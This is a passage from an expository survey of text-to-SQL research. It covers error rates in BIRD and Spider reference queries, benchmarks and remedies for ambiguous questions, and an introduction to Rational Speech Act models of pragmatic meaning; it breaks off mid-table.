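Later audits also found widespread errors, but their estimates differ. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, checked 200 random questions from BIRD's development set by hand and found 68 faulty ones, or 34%. The BIRD team released a revised development set in November 2025, after a review by PhD students and engineers, but it still contained 47 of those 68 errors.

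Zhou and colleagues also built software that looks for errors automatically. It uses four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to write a query for each question, and flags the reference as a possible error when the models agree on a different answer. If each model were right 65% of the time and their mistakes were independent, all four would be wrong together only 1.5% of the time (0.35⁴ ≈ 0.015). Because real models share mistakes, the software also applies 44 rules of thumb, such as checking whether "how many" in the question goes with COUNT in the query, and estimates how reliable each model is for each kind of query.

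It flagged 37.2% of the revised development set. Some flags are false alarms, and some errors escape it. On the hand-checked sample it had flagged 86% of the faulty references and 9% of the sound ones. If e is the true share of faulty references, then

0.372 = 0.86 × e + 0.09 × (1 − e)

which gives e ≈ 0.37, with a margin of error from 30% to 43%. The same method puts Spider 1.0's development set at about 27%.

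| Who checked | What they checked | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | BIRD Mini-Dev, 498 examples | 52.8% |
| Jin and colleagues | Spider 2.0-Snow, 121 public queries | 62.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues | BIRD development set, 200 random examples | 34% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Spider 1.0 development set, estimated by software | about 27% |
| Zhu and Choi | BIRD training set, about 2,500 random examples | 61.1% |

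The figures differ partly because people disagree about what counts as an error. When several films tie for the most ratings, Zhu and Choi count a query that returns only one of them as an error, but BIRD announced in 2023 that it would accept queries with or without the tied results. Ambiguous questions make up 30% of the faulty BIRD examples in Jin and colleagues' audit but only 8% of the errors that Zhou and colleagues collected. Two PhD students who judged the same 298 references for Zhou and colleagues agreed on 86% of them before discussion.

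Zhu and Choi used a stricter definition of error, keeping a corrected query only if it returned a different result from the original. The errors they found were still not trivial: one original query counted tweets with more than 10 likes, although the question was about tweets with more than 1,000.

Zhou and colleagues calculated how a 37% error rate in the reference answers could affect the ranking of systems. Correcting one faulty reference can change the gap between two systems by at most two questions out of 1,534. If the 564 corrections each move the gap in a random direction, the standard deviation of the total shift is at most 2 × √564 ÷ 1,534, or 3.1 percentage points. For 95% confidence that the higher-scoring system is really better, the gap must be at least 1.645 times that, or 5.09 points. On the development set, the top system led each of the next 20 by less than that. The 5.09-point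 threshold is a worst case because similar systems tend to gain or lose on the same questions, which leaves the gap between them unchanged.

BIRD's official ranking uses the hidden test set, and the evidence about that set's quality conflicts. *LuthorSQL* (2026) scored 68.03% on the test set and 59.39% on the development set, and the gap was 19 points on questions of moderate difficulty. Its developers cannot explain either gap. The test references may be cleaner, or the questions may be easier. People scored 92.96%, which is also hard to explain if many references are wrong, unless those people made the same mistakes as the annotators. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the test set shares the development set's flaws, because the two sets rank systems more similarly than their noise calculation predicts, though they acknowledge other explanations. Outsiders can't settle the question while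 the test answers are secret.

### What a 90% score can mean

If 37% of a benchmark's references were faulty and each returned a wrong result, a parser that understood every question perfectly would score 63%. A parser that scored 80% would have to match almost half of the faulty references. In practice, a faulty reference may still return the right result on the benchmark's database, as when the school with the most pupils in K-12 also has the most in grades 1 through 12. The parser may also follow the same mistaken hint as the reference, or choose the same reading of an ambiguous question.

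A model trained on BIRD may learn the annotators' mistakes. When Zhu and Choi trained Kimi-K2.6, an open model, on BIRD's training data, its accuracy on corrected questions fell by 5 to 7 points. When they trained it on a quarter as many examples, all checked by experts, its accuracy rose by 5 to 7 points. In one comparison, a model trained on the uncorrected data used DISTINCT correctly in only 5 of the 30 problems that needed it.

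By the same arithmetic, if 62.8% of all Spider 2.0-Snow references returned wrong results, a system that scored 90.31% would have to reproduce about 85% of the wrong answers, which is implausible. But Jin and colleagues audited the references as they stood on 20 August 2025, and the reference queries changed on 29 October, when XLANG Lab also repaired its scoring software and refreshed the scores of the affected systems. (Its page dates this update to 2024, apparently by mistake, since it comes above entries from 2025.) The 121 audited queries were also not a random sample. The error rate in the current version could be much lower, so the audit doesn't show that the 90.31% is wrong. A system with that score could still be right less than 90% of the time on a company's own database, where there are no published answers to adjust it to.

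Scores on corrected references are easier to interpret. Zhu and Choi tested their systems on a version of BIRD Mini-Dev in which experts had repaired the questions, hints and queries. Kimi-K2.6, trained on checked data with additional rewards for using the hints, scored 93.8% with one attempt per question. When it wrote 16 queries and returned one with the most common result, it scored 94.2%. Five older systems, three of them running on GPT-5.2, scored between 75.7% and 88.2%. Zhu and Choi call their result human-level, but the human score of 92.96% comes from the hidden test set with its original references, so the comparison is approximate.

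They also read every failure that remained after the 16 attempts. On the fully corrected version there were about 29, and in 20 of them the model's reading of the question was valid but differed from the reference. That leaves about nine real mistakes in 498 questions, or 2%. Across their two test versions, most of the real mistakes came from leaving out a condition that can be learned only from the database, such as the need to skip missing values. Similarly, *SpecBridge* reports that models answered 96% to 100% of BIRD questions when the request was fully specified.

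Literal translation of a single, explicit sentence with a known vocabulary is close to solved, and o3-mini's 94% on the Grade Grinder exercises supports this for logic. There is much weaker evidence that models can choose the vocabulary themselves, which the logic tests leave out. The evidence is also much weaker for very large databases, where systems that do well on BIRD scored below 40% on the SQLite questions.

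Some questions have more than one reasonable answer even after careful correction. Zhou and colleagues cite a BIRD question about California schools: "Which active district has the highest average score in Reading?" Each school has its own average score, so the question could mean the district with the highest-scoring school or the district whose schools do best on average. The reference query picks the highest-scoring school, so a parser that averages over each district may name a different district and be marked wrong.

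## Sentences with more than one correct translation

The question about the district with the highest average Reading score has two reasonable translations because there are two ways to combine the schools' averages. Grammar alone can have the same effect. "The man saw the boy with the telescope" can mean that the man looked through the telescope:

∃x ∃y ∃z ∃a (Man(x) ∧ Boy(y) ∧ Telescope(z) ∧ Saw(a) ∧ Agent(a, x) ∧ Patient(a, y) ∧ Instrument(a, z))

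The variable a stands for an event, here the act of seeing. Agent(a, x) means that x did the seeing, Patient(a, y) means that y is the one x saw, and Instrument(a, z) means that x used z to do it. The sentence can also mean that the boy had the telescope:

∃x ∃y ∃z ∃a ∃e (Man(x) ∧ Boy(y) ∧ Telescope(z) ∧ Saw(a) ∧ Agent(a, x) ∧ Patient(a, y) ∧ Have(e) ∧ Agent(e, y) ∧ Patient(e, z))

Here e stands for the boy's state of having the telescope. If a man with no telescope sees a boy carrying one, the formula with Have is true and the formula with Instrument is false. A benchmark that uses either formula as its reference answer will therefore mark the other wrong.

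General knowledge usually settles which meaning of an ambiguous sentence is intended. Stengel-Eskin, Rawlins and Van Durme (2023), in *Zero and Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs*, compare "I ate spaghetti with a fork" and "I ate spaghetti with meatballs". The two sentences have the same form, but people know that a fork is a utensil and meatballs are food. Ambiguity also lets speakers use shorter sentences and leave listeners to work out the rest. A parser that receives one sentence at a time may lack the knowledge or the earlier conversation that a listener would use.

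### The main kinds of ambiguity

| Kind | Example | One interpretation | Another interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget" | The budget applies to both genres | The budget applies only to the thrillers |
| Quantifier scope | "Every cow saw a dog" | All the cows saw the same dog | Each cow may have seen a different dog |
| Pronoun | "Mary saw the woman and she smiled" | Mary smiled | The woman smiled |
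| Conjunction | "The man drank and ate or swam" | He drank, and he also either ate or swam | Either he drank and ate, or he swam |
| Vague database term | "Return the rating of each hotel" | The number of stars | The guests' review score |
| Open choice in a calculation | "Average rental price per day" for a set of films | Work out each film's daily price, then average those | Divide the average price by the average rental period |

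The differences matter when one interpretation is true and another is false. If the man swam but didn't eat or drink, for example, "he drank, and he also either ate or swam" is false and "either he drank and ate, or he swam" is true.

Some of these ambiguities depend on the database. "Return the rating of each hotel" has one translation if the hotels table records only stars, and several if it also records review scores. Researchers often call this vagueness, but "rating", unlike "tall", has only a few possible meanings, which a parser can list. The two ways of calculating a daily price are always different queries, but they return the same number if every film has the same rental period.

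### AmP: looking for both formulas

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues built AmP (Ambiguous Parsing), a dataset generated from sentence templates. It covers attachment, pronouns, conjunctions and two forms of quantifier scope: "every cow saw a dog" and "a cow saw every dog". Each ambiguous sentence comes with two formulas that count as correct. They tested GPT-3.5 and six open models with up to 16 billion parameters, all far weaker than current models.

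In the zero-shot test, the prompt contained the parts needed to build both formulas but no ambiguous sentence. For the telescope sentences, it gave formulas for "the boy saw the man", "the boy saw with the telescope" and "the boy with the telescope", and the model had to combine them in two ways. The score was the share of sentences, out of 200 for each type of ambiguity, for which the model's five most probable outputs included both formulas. It was zero in 28 of the 35 combinations of model and ambiguity type. The highest score was 15%, for Codegen-16B, the largest open model tested, on conjunctions. GPT-3.5 almost always wrote the formula in which the man uses the telescope, but it never produced both formulas for the same sentence.

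In the mixed-prompt test, the prompt contained ten ambiguous sentences of the same type as the test sentence. Some had one kind of formula and the rest had the other. This can happen in practice when software retrieves examples from a dataset whose annotators interpreted similar sentences differently. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues varied the mix from 0 in 10 to 10 in 10 and measured whether the model followed it, using two metrics:

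- **The dataset metric** compares how often the model writes each formula with how often the prompt shows it. Suppose three of the ten examples use the Have formula. If the model writes the Have formula for 25 of 100 test sentences, the Instrument formula for 60 and something wrong for 15, it scores |0.25 − 0.3| + |0.60 − 0.7| = 0.15. A perfect score is 0.
- **The instance metric** compares the probability that the model gives to a formula for a single sentence with the proportion in the prompt, and squares the difference. If the model gives the Have formula a probability of 0.4, it scores (0.4 − 0.3)² = 0.01.

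In the instance metric, a formula's probability is that of its least likely token, divided by the sum of the lowest token probabilities of the two formulas. If these lowest probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1, the formulas get 0.75 and 0.25. The metric does not use the product of the token probabilities, which came out very low for both formulas.

Both metrics are averages over the eleven mixes. A model that ignored the prompt and always split evenly between the two formulas would score 0.55 on the dataset metric and 0.10 on the instance metric. These are the results for Codegen-16B:

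| Ambiguity | Both formulas in the top five, zero-shot | Dataset metric, mixed prompt | Instance metric, mixed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 0% | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| "Every … a" | 0% | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| "A … every" | 0% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Pronoun | 3.5% | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Conjunction | 15% | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| *Always an even split* | – | 0.55 | 0.10 |

The model followed the mix closely for quantifier scope, but for pronouns its probabilities were no closer to the mix than an even split would have been. Llama-13B never wrote a correct formula, so it scored 1.00 on the dataset metric for every type. Its instance scores were between 0.04 and 0.06, so it could still divide its probability sensibly between the two formulas when given them.

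The mixed-prompt test shows that even weak models can reproduce the proportion of interpretations in their prompt. This helps only with datasets that annotate both interpretations, and few do. The test also does not show that a model's own preferences match people's. When three people judged 80 of the sentences, all three chose the same interpretation for 42. For attachment sentences, people's preferences depended on the words used, but Codegen-16B gave most of these sentences the same extreme probability.

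The zeros in the zero-shot test are harder to interpret, because a model that cannot build an unfamiliar formula will fail to produce both translations whether or not it recognises the ambiguity.

### AMBROSIA: recall over interpretations

SQL is a better language for testing whether models recognise ambiguity, because models have seen a lot of it. *AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024) contains 1,277 ambiguous questions about 846 databases in 16 fields, such as banking and health. The ambiguity comes from attachment, scope or a vague database term. People wrote the questions and a clear version of each interpretation, so the dataset can also be used to test whether a model can write the queries when the question is clear.

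The question "What activities does each gym offer?" could be a request for the activities that all the gyms share or for a separate list for each gym. If a model returns only the query for separate lists, it has found one of two interpretations, so its recall is 50%. Precision is the share of returned queries that are correct, so a wrong extra query would reduce it from 100% to 50%. AllFound is the share of questions for which the model finds every interpretation.

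The prompt told the models that a question might be ambiguous and that they should write a query for each interpretation. Llama 3-70B had the best recall on ambiguous questions, 30.7%, compared with 64.5% on the clear versions. It found all the interpretations for 1.9% of the ambiguous questions. GPT-4o's recall was 27.1% on ambiguous questions and 63.4% on clear ones. It found all the interpretations for 0.4% of the ambiguous questions, which rose to 4.5% when the prompt included one worked example.

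Llama's recall is about what one would expect from a model that writes only one query per question. The ambiguous questions have 2.3 interpretations on average, so a model that picked one and got it right 64.5% of the time would have a recall of about 28%. When Llama wrote a correct query for a question with ambiguous attachment, it applied the modifying phrase to both nouns 98% of the time, so its choice of interpretation was also predictable.

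These models date from 2024, and newer ones do better. Another limitation is that a language model generated the databases, which are small and tidy. The AmbiQT benchmark (Bhaskar et al., 2023) instead makes Spider's questions ambiguous by altering its databases. For example, it replaces one column with two synonymous ones, such as "singer" and "performer". The databases are otherwise realistic, but few real ones store the same thing twice under different names.

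### SpecBridge: choices that models do not mention

Many ambiguities in data analysis concern how to calculate a number, and the choice of method can change a conclusion. An influential study of public debt averaged economic growth within each country before averaging across countries, so a country with one year of high debt counted as much as a country with many. When other economists corrected the data and counted every year equally, average growth in high-debt countries rose from −0.1% to 2.2% a year.

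Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, tested whether models tell the user about such choices. In one of their examples, a user asks for the average rental price per day of films. Suppose one film rents for $6 for two days and another for $6 for six days. Their daily prices are $3 and $1, which average $2.00. But dividing the average price, $6, by the average period, four days, gives $1.50. Both answers are reasonable.

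Xu and colleagues' method, SpecBridge, writes three versions of a request:

- one that clearly asks for the average of each film's daily price;
- one that clearly asks for the average price divided by the average rental period;
- one that leaves the choice open by asking for "the average rental price per day".

A request set contains three versions of a request, one open to two answers and two clear ones with one answer each. If a model answers both clear requests correctly but gives only one answer to the open request, it could work out the other answer but did not report it. AmP's zero-shot test could not distinguish this from a model being unable to work out the other answer.

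To find realistic choices, Xu and colleagues looked for BIRD and Spider questions that a model got wrong as worded but right when given an exact description of the reference query. The wording of these questions was at fault, sometimes because it left a choice open. Software then built new queries on benchmark databases and applied one such choice to each. A language model wrote the requests, and other checks removed sets whose three versions differed in more than the choice. Two of the researchers reviewed the remaining 307 sets without seeing any results and kept 232. They then dropped the kinds of choice on which nearly all benchmark references agree, which left 204.

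They tested two models from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and two from OpenAI, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The prompt asked each model to state any important assumption that the request did not settle, and to write SQL for any other interpretation that the request supported. The models answered 80% to 98% of the clear requests correctly. These are the shares of open requests for which they returned both interpretations, counting only the sets in which they had answered both clear requests correctly:

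- Claude Sonnet 5.5: 58%
- GPT-6 Sol: 48%
- Claude Haiku 4.5: 31%
- GPT-6 Luna: 15%

The models correctly calculated 72% to 94% of the interpretations they had missed when the request clearly asked for them. In most misses, then, the model could calculate the interpretation but did not report it. In the film example, all four models averaged the daily prices. Sonnet and GPT-6 Luna mentioned that there was a choice, but only Sonnet also gave the other calculation.

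Ties were the hardest case. A request for the top ten items does not specify what to do if two items tie for tenth place, and the choice is hidden in a LIMIT clause at the end of the query. No model returned both interpretations for more than one of the 22 sets that involved ties. Sampling a model five times did not help much either. On 55 randomly chosen sets, five samples of plain SQL from any one model included both interpretations for at most 14 sets, whereas a single response from Sonnet that included an explanation did so for 34.

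The models rarely made the opposite mistake of raising a choice that the wording had already settled. None did so more than once in its 204 responses. A system could therefore ask for more alternatives without immediately giving the user many false alarms.

The pattern is similar on AMBROSIA. When given the clear version of the question, the four models wrote a correct query for 49% to 66% of the interpretations they had missed.

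### What a single reference answer hides

BIRD and Spider cannot detect unreported choices, because their reference queries contain the same unreported choices. These choices also depend on who wrote the reference. When a question asks for an extreme, such as the tallest person, and does not mention ties, BIRD's and Spider's own references return a single row more than 90% of the time. Spider also includes questions from two older datasets about geography and restaurants, where the references return a single row for only 21 of 247 such questions. A parser that always follows one convention will be wrong on the other group.

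Where the wording of a BIRD development question left a choice open, Xu and colleagues rewrote its reference query to follow the other interpretation. This changed the answer for 156 questions, about one in ten of the set. They gave the four models 137 questions with such choices, and two of the researchers judged both interpretations valid for 79 of them. On those 79, 25% of the models' answers matched BIRD's reference. Accepting either interpretation raised accuracy to 57%.

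The increase is large partly because it is measured on the 79 questions where the choice matters. It comes from 99 answers, which would add about 1.6 points to the average score across the four models and all 1,534 development questions.

Some of the disputed references also look like mistakes. For "How many of the banned cards are white border?", BIRD's reference query returns 258 because it counts some cards more than once, while counting each card once gives 89. The audits of BIRD's references classed such double counting as an error, but Xu and colleagues treat it as a legitimate interpretation. On questions about ties and counting, 90 of the models' answers matched the alternative query and 37 matched the reference, which suggests that the models often understood the question better than the annotators. The rise from 25% to 57% therefore reflects both real ambiguity and some bad references.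 A parser's developer needs to distinguish the two in order to correct the bad references and add a second reference for each ambiguous question.

### Getting a model to produce every interpretation

One remedy is to interpret a question before translating it into SQL. In *Disambiguate First Parse Later* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025), a language model first lists the question's possible meanings in plain English. For "return the rating of each hotel", it might write "How many stars were assigned to each hotel?" A second model, trained to add missing meanings, might then add one about guests' review scores. A third translates each meaning into SQL as if it were a clear question.

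The trained model raised the share of AmbiQT questions for which the system produced every interpretation from 26% to 53%, but on AMBROSIA the share rose only from 17% to 19%. The difference is probably because the model was trained on altered Spider questions similar to AmbiQT's. The SQL step also limits the result. Even when the researchers supplied AMBROSIA's own lists of meanings, the system produced all the correct queries for only 49% of the questions.

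Training a model on sets of answers works much better on AMBROSIA. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model called IntentRL. The model writes several interpretations, each with its own query, and receives a reward that depends on the type of question:

- If the question is ambiguous, the reward is recall. Finding one of two correct answers earns 1/2.
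- If the question is clear, the reward is precision. Writing three queries of which one is correct earns 1/3.

The recall reward encourages the model to produce more interpretations, and the precision reward penalizes invalid ones. Training requires only the correct answers, so nobody has to write out or label the interpretations. IntentRL found every interpretation for 74.1% of the ambiguous questions in its AMBROSIA test set, compared with 3.8% for the same model before training and 18.3% for a 235-billion-parameter model with the same prompt.

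Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reached 58.8% on AMBROSIA but only 9.1% on AmbiQT, which none of these models had seen in training. IntentRL reached 49.1% on AmbiQT. This suggests that the model mostly learned the patterns of one dataset from fine-tuning, and learned something more general about looking for alternatives from the rewards.

A third approach keeps the same model but changes how it generates text. The top results of beam search are often the same query with different formatting or table order. Jiang, Mitsopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Decoding for Diverse Text-to-SQL under Schema Ambiguity*, give the example "Show German books", which could mean books by German authors or from German publishers. When the model chooses which table to join, it gives nearly all the probability to one, and the search drops the other.

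SchemaBeam measures in advance how similar the names of the tables and columns are in meaning. During generation, it raises the scores of names similar to the model's first choice. The increase is always smaller than the gap between the first choice and the runner-up, so the first choice stays on top. For example, if the model gives "author" a raw score of 10 and "publisher" a score of 6, then "publisher" is only e⁻⁴, or 2%, as probable as "author", because raw scores become probabilities through the exponential function. The method can raise the score of "publisher" by at most 80% of the gap of 4, to 9.2, which makes it up to 45% as probable and much more likely to survive the search. This adds only about 10% to the generation time. But the method handles only ambiguity about which table or column a word means, not ambiguity about ties or averages.

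Xu and colleagues' remedy, Decide-Then-Answer, builds on their finding that models can usually calculate the interpretations they leave out. In one call, the model decides whether the request is ambiguous and rewrites it once for each interpretation. It then answers each version in a separate call, so a clear request takes two calls. The software runs the queries and merges identical results. The table shows the share of ambiguous questions for which each remedy produced every interpretation.

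| Remedy | Test | Without the remedy | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| List interpretations first, fill gaps, then parse | AMBROSIA | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| | AmbiQT | 12.3% | 53.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on sets of answers (IntentRL) | AMBROSIA | 3.8% | 74.1% |
| | AmbiQT | 9.3% | 49.1% |
| Diverse decoding (SchemaBeam), top five outputs | AmbiQT, ambiguous columns | 16% | 44% |
| | AmbiQT, ambiguous joins | 40% | 77% |
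| Decide-Then-Answer, against a single answer | AMBROSIA | 9% | 38% |
| | SpecBridge's request sets | 0% | 63% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the models, baselines and test questions differ. IntentRL's lead on AMBROSIA is partly due to its training on other questions from the same benchmark. Decide-Then-Answer had no such training and worked on both tests without giving more wrong answers to clear requests.

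### Asking the user

A system can also ask the user what they meant. The multi-turn benchmark *BIRD-INTERACT* tests this with 600 tasks. Annotators started with clear questions and added about four ambiguities to each task. Some are vague phrases such as "elderly people", and others come from deleting a definition the system needs. A language model plays the user and answers the system's questions. The system may ask only a few more questions than there are ambiguities.

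In one version of the test, the conversation follows a fixed pattern, and in the other, the model works as an agent and decides when to ask the user, look at the database or submit a query. Each task has a follow-up request, which the model receives only if it solves the first. GPT-5 solved 14.5% of the first requests in the fixed-pattern version and 29.2% in the agent version.

Besides ambiguity, these tasks involve other difficulties, such as long queries and changes to the database, so the low scores do not measure clarification alone. But Huo et al. found direct evidence that GPT-5 asked poor questions. It solved significantly more tasks when they gave it the clarifying conversations that Qwen3-Coder and o3-mini had held with the simulated user. There are no comparable results here for GPT-5's successors.

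A system should also avoid asking when the answer would make no difference. Yin, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Ambiguity*, describe AIR, a system that checks this before it asks. Their example is "Show $150 wellness programs and day spas", and the system works as follows:

1. One prompt asks a language model for the most likely interpretation, which is that both the programs and the spas should cost $150.
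2. Another prompt contains that interpretation and asks for a different one that the question also supports. The model suggests that the price applies only to the wellness programs.
3. The software writes a query for each interpretation and runs both. They return two rows and six rows, so the ambiguity matters. If the results were identical, it would drop one interpretation.
4. The system shows the user both interpretations with their results and asks which one they meant.

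Comparing results has a drawback if the user saves the query, because two interpretations that return the same rows today may return different ones after someone adds data to the database.

Yin and colleagues compared AIR, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with IntentRL on 440 AMBROSIA questions, of which 131 were ambiguous. When the models had access to the whole database, IntentRL found every correct answer for 82% of the questions and AIR for 76%. When they had only the names of the tables and columns, as privacy rules may require, IntentRL did so for 66% and AIR for 70%. AIR was much better at returning exactly the right set of answers, which it did for 49% of the questions with the full database, against 20% for IntentRL.

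IntentRL returned more answers than necessary for 76% of the questions and AIR for 33%. But Yin and colleagues say IntentRL always writes five queries, whereas its developers set five as the maximum and report 74.7% precision on clear questions. IntentRL may therefore give too many answers less often in normal use. AIR is slow, taking about 40 seconds per question, because it calls the model several times in sequence.

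### Asking or showing several answers

Most commercial assistants either ask the user to clarify or answer under one interpretation. Snowflake's Cortex Analyst, for example, declines to answer a question it classes as ambiguous and offers clearer questions to choose from. Otherwise it gives one result and states how it interpreted the question. Xu and colleagues simulated conversations to compare these behaviours with Decide-Then-Answer. Compared with asking a clarifying question, showing the answers at once saved 35 user turns per 100 requests on AMBROSIA questions and 41 on their own request sets. It also ended with the right answer slightly more often, but needed between one and two additional model calls per request.

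The simulated user always recognised the intended interpretation, but a real user shown two similar numbers might not. Explaining the difference is therefore as important as showing both results. "Rated by guests" and "rated by stars" are easy to tell apart, but "the average of the averages" and "the average over all records" are not. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues tested how real users respond to their systems' explanations or questions.

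Showing several answers works best when the system can work out all the interpretations, there are only a few of them, and running a query does no harm. It is a poor choice in other situations:

- **There are too many combinations.** A request with four independent two-way ambiguities has sixteen interpretations. Saparina and Lapata, who limit IntentRL to five, suggest that clarifying questions may be better beyond that number.
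- **Only the user has the missing information.** If the database does not define "elderly", the system cannot list every possible age limit, but the user can state one.
- **The request is for an action.** If "Cancel my meetings with Ana and Ben tomorrow" could mean joint meetings or all meetings with either person, the software should ask before it cancels anything.

Yin and colleagues point out that a false alarm makes the user answer one unnecessary question or ignore an extra result, while a missed ambiguity can leave the user with a wrong number and no sign that anything is wrong. This favours systems that report too many interpretations over systems that report too few, at least until the alerts become so frequent that people stop reading them.

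Once the user has chosen an interpretation, the system should keep the original wording, though many systems rewrite the whole request as a new question. Xu and colleagues found that adding the user's choice as one extra clause produced correct queries for 80.7% of the interpretations they tested. The two common ways of rewriting scored 8.5 and 10.5 points lower. The rewritten requests usually kept the user's choice but lost something else, such as a formula or an output column.

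### What a list of interpretations leaves out

Recall and AllFound count every interpretation on the list equally, but people find some better than others. "The man saw the boy with the telescope" leaves many readers undecided, but "The man saw the boy with the puppy" doesn't, although its grammar also allows two formulas. Whether the list should include the formula in which the man uses the puppy to see the boy depends on how unlikely an interpretation must be to be left out.

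Benchmark designers already make that judgement. Xu and colleagues rejected 75 of their 307 request sets, mostly because the wording of the open request favoured one interpretation or a convention settled the choice. They thus removed interpretations they considered too unlikely, but gave any they considered just likely enough the same weight as the obvious one.

The systems' own scores are not a reliable substitute. SchemaBeam deliberately raises the probability of less likely interpretations, and ordinary masking unintentionally distorts the relative probabilities of valid outputs. Sampling the model many times would mostly show which interpretation it prefers, and Codegen-16B's preferences did not vary with the words as people's did.

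For "Return the rating of each hotel", a useful system would also need to know which rating the user probably wants, so that it could put that answer first or leave out the other. Even if nine users in ten meant the guest rating, a system that listed the star rating first and the guest rating second would still have perfect recall.

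## Pragmatic meaning as a probability distribution

If nine in ten users who ask for the rating of each hotel mean the guest rating, a full account of the question's meaning should give that interpretation a probability of about 0.9. Counting users works only for questions that many people have already asked. Research on pragmatic meaning offers a way to calculate the probabilities from what the listener already believes and what else the speaker could have said.

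### From Grice's maxims to probabilities

Grice treated conversation as cooperation. Speakers normally try to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear, and he called these expectations "maxims". The maxims make explicit the premises behind the inference from "some" to "not all" that Mill described. *The Rational Speech Act Framework* (Degen, 2023) lists these premises for "Alex ate some of the cookies": "all" would have been relevant and more informative, a speaker who knew that Alex ate them all would have said so, and the speaker knows whether Alex did. It follows that Alex did not eat them all.

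In this form, the inference holds if all the premises are true and fails otherwise. But real listeners have degrees of confidence. They may be fairly sure that the speaker saw the whole plate, or know that Alex rarely leaves a cookie behind.

In 2012 the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman published the rational speech acts (RSA) model, which turns Grice's reasoning into three small calculations. It describes a listener who imagines a speaker, who imagines a simpler listener who takes words literally. In the formulas, u is the utterance, s is a possible state of the world, and P(s) is the probability the listener gives to s before hearing anything.

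- **Literal listener:** L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) if u is true in s, and 0 if it is false
- **Speaker:** S(u | s) ∝ exp(α × (log L₀(s | u) − cost(u)))
- **Pragmatic listener:** L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and dividing each candidate's value by the total makes the results add up to 1. The speaker prefers utterances that would lead a literal listener to the true state, and avoids those that take effort (the cost). The number α sets how strict this preference is. At 0 the speaker picks utterances at random, and at very high values always picks the best one. The pragmatic listener then reasons backwards from the utterance to the states in which a speaker would probably have chosen it.

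### "Some" against "all"

Suppose two states are equally likely at first: Alex ate some but not all of the cookies, or Alex ate all of them. The speaker can say "some" or "all", each with zero utterance cost, and α is 1, so the speaker's probabilities are proportional to L₀.

| | Some but not all | All |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener, on hearing "some" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Literal listener, on hearing "all" | 0 | 1 |
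| Chance that the speaker says "some" in this state | 1 | 1/3 |
| Chance that the speaker says "all" in this state | 0 | 2/3 |
| Pragmatic listener, on hearing "some" | 3/4 | 1/4 |

"Some" is true in both states, so the literal listener learns nothing from it. A speaker who knows that Alex ate everything can use either word, but "all" is twice as likely to lead the literal listener to the right state, so this speaker says "some" only one time in three. A speaker who knows that Alex left a cookie has to say "some". When the pragmatic listener hears "some", the state where Alex left a cookie therefore has a weight of 1 and the state where Alex ate everything has a weight of 1/3, which normalize to probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4.

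These numbers depend on the assumptions. If α is 4, the probability of "some but not all" rises to 17/18, or 94%. If the listener starts out 90% sure that Alex ate everything, hearing "some" lowers that to 75%, so the listener draws Grice's inference but still thinks Alex probably ate everything. Unlike the all-or-nothing argument, the model allows this combination, as Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021) point out in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*.

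Frank and Goodman first tested the model on pictures. Suppose a speaker has to pick out one of three shapes, a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, with a single word. On hearing "blue", a literal listener would consider the two blue shapes equally likely. RSA with α = 1 gives the square 0.6 and the circle 0.4, because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle". Goodman and Frank describe the experiment in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*. People divided $100 between the possible answers, and other bets measured which object they expected before any word was spoken. The correlation between model and bets was around 0.99, though the test used only three shapes and one-word messages.

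A later experiment tested Grice's assumption that the speaker knows the facts. Participants read a speaker's statement that some of the letters had checks inside, and the researchers varied whether the speaker had opened all the letters. RSA predicts a weaker "not all" inference when the speaker has opened only some of them, and participants' judgements matched this prediction.

### A word with an open threshold

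Cookies come in whole numbers, and "some" has a fixed literal meaning. Adjectives like "strong" are harder because, like "tall", they leave their threshold θ open. Lipkin and colleagues imagine a population of tug-of-war players whose strength follows a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, so that about two thirds of them are between 30 and 70. "Jack is strong" then becomes

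strength(jack) > θ

A listener who knew θ could cut off the part of the curve below it and rescale the rest.

| θ | Share of players who count as strong | Jack's expected strength |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 84% | 55.8 |
| 50 | 50% | 66.0 |
| 70 | 16% | 80.5 |

The literal listener can't usefully infer the threshold θ along with Jack's strength, because the sentence is true more often when the threshold is lower. If thresholds of 30, 50 and 70 start out equally likely, the literal listener ends up giving them probabilities of 56%, 33% and 11%. Goodman and Lassiter (2014), in *Probabilistic Semantics and Pragmatics*, ran the calculation with a very wide range of thresholds and found that the estimate of strength barely moved from where it began, which would leave "strong" with almost no meaning.

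The solution, which Lassiter and Goodman introduced in 2013, is to let the pragmatic listener infer θ. This listener imagines a speaker who already has a threshold in mind and who would not bother to say "strong" unless the word was informative. The listener then works out the threshold and the strength together:

L₁(s, θ | "strong") ∝ P(s) × P(θ) × S("strong" | s, θ)

*Fixing free parameters*, a chapter of an online textbook on such models, does this for "expensive", with α = 2, a cost of 1 for the adjective and a cost of 0 for silence. The same settings work for Jack. If "strong" is true of Jack, hearing it multiplies the probability that a literal listener gives to his real strength by 1 ÷ the share of players who count as strong. At θ = 70 this factor is 6.3, so the speaker's weight for speaking is 6.3² × e⁻², or 5.4, against 1 for silence, and the speaker says "strong" 84% of the time.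 At θ = 30 the factor is 1.2, and the speaker usually stays silent.

| θ | Chance that Jack qualifies | Chance that the speaker then says "strong" | Product | Probability of θ after hearing "strong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
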